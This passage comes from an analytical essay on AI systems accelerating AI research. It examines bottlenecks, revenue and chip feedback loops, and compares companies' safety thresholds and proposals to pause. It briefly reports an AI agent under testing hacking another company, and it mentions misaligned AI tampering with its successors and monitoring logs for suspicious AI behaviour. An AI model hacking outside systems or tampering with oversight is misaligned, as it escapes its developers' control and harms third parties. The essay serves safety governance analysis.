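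A larger workforce can also waste effort. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research effort speeds up discovery only tenfold. Copies of one AI model may waste more than people do, because they tend to have the same ideas. Salvaggio argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that a self-improving system needs variety, and that agents working alone tend to converge.

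Salvaggio describes a test of AI agents on open-ended research in the summer of 2026. Researchers gave the agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but stuck with approaches that had plainly failed. This supports Lambert's view of the models available at the time. It doesn't show how long the weakness will last, and Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough.

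A shortage of data could limit some abilities but not others. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI development after 2028. In coding and mathematics, models can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. Much of AI research works this way too, because an agent can change training code and measure the result. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow experiment.

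A shortage of data might therefore hold back AI in most of the economy without holding back the loop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, in which AI research would speed up while most customers saw little change.

Training also takes time, sometimes three months or more per run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the time each cycle takes matters more than most models of the loop allow for. Suppose a new generation arrives every three months and multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16. Capability rises 1,024-fold in a year, and each year's gain is far larger than the last. With a fixed three-month cycle, though, capability never becomes infinite at a finite date, because that would require the time per generation to fall rapidly towards zero. Companies can shorten the cycle by improving a finished model instead of training a new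 one, but nobody knows how short it can get.

METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

This is the best-informed judgement available, and it suggests that an immediate halt is unlikely. It is weaker evidence about whether software improvements alone could drive runaway progress, because Anthropic can keep buying chips during that year. If a company relieves every shortage by spending more, its record will not show what would happen if it could no longer do so.

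### From revenue to chips

The slower loop runs through customers, whose payments help buy the chips for the next models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in spring 2026 that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in the first months of 2026.

Combined revenue growth can speed up like this even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Suppose OpenAI grows 3.5-fold every year, Anthropic grows 10-fold, and Anthropic starts with a tenth of the total. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd therefore watches whether Anthropic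 keeps growing at the same rate once it can no longer win customers from OpenAI.

In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the strengths of the algorithmic and economic loops add up. If the algorithmic loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops have to contribute another 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1. Counting only the money that goes into training compute, this would take a budget increase of about 7 percent for each ECI point. If the ECI rose 15 points in 2025, revenue grew by about 10 percent per point that year, which would put the combined loop above the threshold.

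That calculation is too generous. Some of the new revenue came from customers who were only just discovering what older models could do. The formula also assumes that companies can turn extra money into chips at an unchanged price, but chip factories can't expand fast enough for that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from the first half of 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year, much more slowly than revenue.

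The number of AI systems doing research can grow faster than the supply of chips, because a more efficient model needs fewer chips to do the same work. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms don't increase the number of full-scale experiments a company can run, so the elasticity σ would matter even more.

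Rental prices for chips show whether demand is growing faster than supply. Todd reports that they used to fall about 30 percent a year, then rose 30 percent in four months, leaving them about 46 percent above the old trend. He expects the price of compute to approach the value of the work it can do. A chip that rented for $2 an hour could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so if those workers became as useful as office staff, the price could rise a lot.

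AI companies could also run short of money. Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors fund most of these companies' spending based on expectations, so a loss of confidence could slow chip purchases even while revenue was growing. Funding was still available in November 2026, when, according to Salvaggio, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

Local opposition to data centres may be a more direct constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

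The size of the economy eventually limits the economic loop, and a stronger loop reaches that limit sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined yearly revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. If that tripled every year, it would reach $8.1 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US GDP. If it grew 8-fold every year, it would exceed the whole of US GDP within three years.

### Which series would move first

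If the loop strengthened, the earliest change would probably be in how companies divide their chips between research and serving customers. Lambert proposed this as a test in 2025. If research sped up further research, companies would put a growing share of their compute into it. A falling share would suggest that they saw no such opportunity.

Among the public data series, chip rental prices would probably rise first, because demand can jump within weeks while supply stays almost fixed. Revenue would follow over the next few months, unless companies kept so many chips for their own research that they had fewer left to serve customers. In that case, revenue growth could slow just as the loop grew stronger. Chip sales would respond last, because manufacturers need time to add capacity.

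If the loop stalled, share prices might fall first, since investors trade on what they expect. But share prices fall for many other reasons, so a drop in chip rental prices soon afterwards would be better evidence. Falling rental prices and cancelled orders would suggest that money or demand had run out, while high rental prices and flat chip sales would suggest a shortage of chips. Chips already installed would keep working, so a financial shock would slow the algorithmic loop only gradually.

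### How soon each limit would bind

A limit protects people only if it slows the loop before AI becomes too capable to control. The table lists what we would observe if each limit were slowing the loop, and roughly when that might happen.

| Limit | What would show it binding | When it might bind |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | Teams with more AI labour but the same chips get no faster | Almost at once if σ is near 0, perhaps never if it is well above 1 |
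| Training compute | With training compute held constant, better algorithms add less and less capability | Once algorithms outgrow the available chips |
| Harder problems | Each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the one before | From the start if r is below 1, later if r falls |
| Duplicated work | Doubling the number of agents produces few new findings | As soon as companies run very large numbers of agents |
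| Data | Scores on hard-to-check tasks level off while coding scores keep rising | Around 2028 for internet text, much later for tasks that computers can check |
| Tasks AI can't do | The same few human tasks hold up every project | After AI has sped up everything else |
| Training time | Finished ideas wait for the next training run, and the interval between runs stops shrinking | After research has become much faster than training |
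| Money and chip supply | Companies cancel orders, or rents stay high while chip sales stall | Within a few years, and mainly for the economic loop |

Efficiency would rise much further if a limit stopped the acceleration late rather than early. If AI does all the research and r stays constant, the pace of progress is proportional to efficiency raised to the power 1 − 1/r, which is the cube root of efficiency when r is 1.5. Efficiency would then have risen eightfold by the time the pace had doubled, and a thousandfold by the time the pace had risen tenfold, when the same chips could run a thousand times as many AI researchers.

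Experimental compute is the most promising early limit on the loop, and companies could test it now by giving some teams more AI labour but no more chips. Training time and the tasks AI can't do are much less reassuring limits, because their effects would be hardest to see while the rest of research was still slow. They might stop capability from growing without bound and still leave AI far ahead of the people supervising it.

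## Whether an alarm would leave time to act

A warning is useful only if someone can finish acting on it in time. The automatic shutdown at Chicago Pile-1 took two seconds, while the power doubled every minute. The researchers at Peter Lake could stop adding fertiliser the day their indicators crossed limits they had set in advance. AI companies' nearest equivalents are the thresholds in their safety policies. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which provides a first real test of this approach.

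### The thresholds companies have set

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
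- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The doubling refers to overall progress. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Twice that pace would be two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. Because compute and algorithms contribute equally, if compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before to set off the alarm, as in Cotra's calculation.

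Anthropic revised this threshold in July to make clear that steady or slowing progress would not meet it, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company reasons that whatever has been offsetting AI's help might keep doing so. That makes sense for an alarm meant to catch runaway growth. But if AI were making research much more productive while harder problems cancelled out the gain, the loop could strengthen without setting off the alarm.

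The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, measured against the researchers' 2024 baseline. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI labels the speed test a lagging indicator. After three months at that speed, a company has already made as much progress as it would have made in 15 months at the 2024 pace.

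The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates acceleration from automation. One threshold is for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The other is for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind lists both as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 31 percent.

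| Threshold | Leads or lags the loop | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Leads if based on expectations, lags if based on results | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Work on security, monitoring and testing, and published risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Leads | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
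| OpenAI, Critical | Leads for the AI scientist, lags for the speed test | The same | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Lags | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale use, including inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Leads, but only just before full automation | The same | The same |

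Each company decides for itself whether its alarm has gone off. Only OpenAI's Critical level comes with an explicit halt, and that level would be reached last.

### Forethought's proposal to pause by default

Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (March 2025) proposed setting the danger level at AI that triples the pace of software progress compared with 2020–23, with two warning signs below that level.

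The first warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. Companies would measure their progress every two months to catch it. The second sign is AI that can do many research tasks on its own. It is meant to catch a sudden jump from little acceleration to a great deal. For example, a company might argue that a model that cannot complete five out of ten set tasks could not speed up research much.

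If a company saw either sign, it would pause development unless it already had strong protections. These include security that could withstand a hostile state, safeguards against misaligned AI tampering with its successors, and an outside organisation that approves major decisions. If progress had doubled for unclear reasons, the company would also pause while it investigated the cause. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, work continues unless the company decides to stop it.

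Forethought's alarm would also go off sooner. In Anthropic's example, when algorithms improve at twice the usual pace, a year brings a ninefold gain from algorithms and a threefold gain from compute. The combined 27-fold gain equals a year and a half of overall progress at the usual pace. Forethought's alarm therefore sounds when overall progress is 1.5 times as fast, while Anthropic's sounds at Forethought's danger level. The comparison is approximate because the two use different baseline periods.

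The 18-month window makes Forethought's measure slow, though. If the pace of software progress tripled overnight, it would take nine months for the window to contain three years' worth of progress. Forethought therefore suggested a shorter test, a year's progress in six months, for cases where AI is very likely the cause. This test would detect the same change after three months, but the company would have to know why its progress had sped up.

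### How Anthropic's alarm went off

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

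Anthropic changed the threshold during these months. The February version of the policy described it as compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic reworded it in April after readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic revised it again in July, a week before the date on which the next risk report assessed its models. The company published its reasons and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even so, outsiders have trouble checking an alarm if its definition changes as the models get closer to triggering it.

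Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. Its main finding, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), was that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models, so the company had lost some of its leading indicators just as it came close to the threshold.

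The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for this one, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did review the report's section on automated research as part of its wider assessment of the company.

The next steps came within three weeks. Most of the statements below come from Anthropic's filings for its share listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of those filings.

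| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR judges it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
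| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and what it expects from future models |

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

Whether the threshold had been crossed earlier is still disputed. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it had been, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed it. Part of the dispute is about rounding, since METR estimated a 1.9-fold speedup, just short of a doubling, with uncertainty extending well to either side of 2.

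AI's exact share of the speedup matters less here than it does for estimating the strength of the loop. The policy requires only that automation plausibly contributed a substantial amount, so both METR's 80 percent and Tadepalli's estimate of under half could satisfy it. The condition that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration is harder to judge, because it depends on bottlenecks that may not have appeared yet.

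Anthropic could declare the threshold met before its benchmark results showed a clear doubling because it relied on expectations, but this also means that outsiders can't check its judgement. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, or identify the models that would cause it. Anthropic also redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models.

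### What the alarm changed

At first, little changed in public. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported about a week later that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its stock market debut.

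Under the policy, Anthropic plans four kinds of work at this threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- a central log of all critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or by AI systems
- systematic tests of whether Claude's behaviour and inclinations are safe
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its reward programme do

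The log is the measure most relevant to a self-accelerating loop, because it could help people keep track of research that AI increasingly does. Anthropic has to report on all four measures, with at least one outside reviewer. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them.

The policy also lists much stronger protections that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should have at this threshold, but it does not commit Anthropic to adopting them on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes the February version, Anthropic itself commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap at the threshold. Anthropic calls those goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

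Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. The first is unlikely while competitors are close, and the second requires knowledge of their safeguards that Anthropic may not have. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

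X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after tests showed that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This shows that a company can pause at least some work in response to a test. But a test of hacking skill is easier to act on than an estimate of acceleration, because the danger is concrete and the result applies to one model.

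Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The month before, an AI agent under testing had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and officials had been taken by surprise, according to X-Risk Daily. The company slowed down because of an incident rather than a warning.

### Adding up the delays

Whether an alarm leaves enough time depends on how long it takes to notice the change, decide what to do, and put safeguards in place. Events in 2026 give a rough idea of each delay.

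In the earlier worked example, a doubled pace took about six months to stand out from the noise. Nearly four months passed between 15 July, when METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold, and the company's statement on 10 November. Safeguards can also take months to build. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal on 19 February of building the internal testing system that its policy calls for at the threshold, and completed it seven and a half months later, on 6 October. That was almost three months ahead of schedule, but the system covers only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Security against hostile states would probably take much longer.

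Suppose the pace of progress has just reached twice its old level and doubles again every year. Nobody has measured this doubling time, so a year is only an assumption. After t months the pace is 2 × 2^(t/12) times the old one. Adding this up over a total delay of T months gives

progress = 34.6 × (2^(T/12) − 1)

measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Safeguards | Total (months) | Pace by then | Progress meanwhile (months at the old pace) |
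|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend data, safeguards not started | 6 | 4 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 5.5 | 60 |
| Internal records, quick decision | 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 33 |
| Internal records, safeguards ready | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 9 |

In the top row, the safeguards arrive more than five months after the pace has doubled again, and by then the models have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. This row may overstate the delay, since Anthropic probably spent part of the four months from July to November noticing the change, not just deciding what to do. The middle row is based roughly on the eleven weeks that METR spent at Anthropic and the 30 days that the policy gives outside reviewers to comment. In that row, the safeguards arrive only two weeks before the next doubling. If the pace doubled every six months instead, only the safeguards in the bottom row would arrive in time.

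Preparing safeguards before the alarm therefore helps more than detecting the change faster. Early preparation saves seven and a half months, while faster detection (moving from the top row to the middle one) saves six. Anthropic, for example, had its testing system ready five weeks before it declared the threshold met.

Lowering the alarm threshold would gain the company little time. If the pace doubles every year, it reaches 1.5 times its old level five months before it doubles. But a 50 percent rise takes about ten months to show up in the trend as clearly as a doubling does in six, so the alarm would sound only about a month earlier. To gain the full five months, the company would need a faster way to detect the rise, such as a randomised comparison of each new model with the last.

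If the company pauses, its progress stops while it builds the safeguards, so the seven and a half months no longer count and the middle row becomes as good as the bottom one. This is the best argument for Forethought's approach, which also makes the decision quicker by settling in advance what happens when the alarm goes off. But a pause at one company doesn't stop its competitors. A rival three months behind that kept its pace would take the lead halfway through a six-month pause.

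### Anthropic's call for an option to slow down

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Anthropic expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that a company could pause alone immediately, but said this would mainly change who was in front.

Several well-resourced companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions. They would need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also have to verify that the others had stopped, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Arms control treaties have solved similar problems, but building the inspection systems and the trust took decades.

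Verification is even harder if the loop is driven by better algorithms. When progress depends mainly on chips, rivals can estimate a company's pace from the chips it owns. Forethought points out that rapid software progress would remove this check. A company that had stopped buying hardware could appear to comply while its models kept improving.

Outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access to data and systems comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would track AI's share of the research and report incidents. This could help people notice an acceleration sooner, provided Anthropic lets the evaluators publish more than it let METR publish. Verifying a pause would require such evaluators at every leading company.

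Critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the share filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own. In his reading, its core business plan is "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage.

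Anthropic's position is consistent if a pause by one company would leave the least careful developers in the lead. But if every company makes the same argument, none of them will slow down until a verification system exists, and they all have commercial reasons not to hurry to build one. With a law, no company would have to slow down first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps, and writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

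### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

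A limit on capability has an advantage over an alarm for acceleration, because nobody has to work out whether progress has sped up or why. A company stops at the agreed level however quickly it gets there. But it has to test often enough to avoid overshooting. A company that tests every three months would have to test about every three weeks if its pace quadrupled.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. A company can calculate perplexity during training, long before it releases a model, so this measure could provide early warning.

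Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could use it to keep raising its models' abilities.

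Kaplan's objection is especially serious for detecting a self-accelerating loop. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning caused the speedups at OpenAI and Anthropic, a limit on perplexity would have missed much of both. A benchmark index would reflect such gains, but companies can tune their models to benchmarks too, and they would have more reason to score low if a high score required them to stop.
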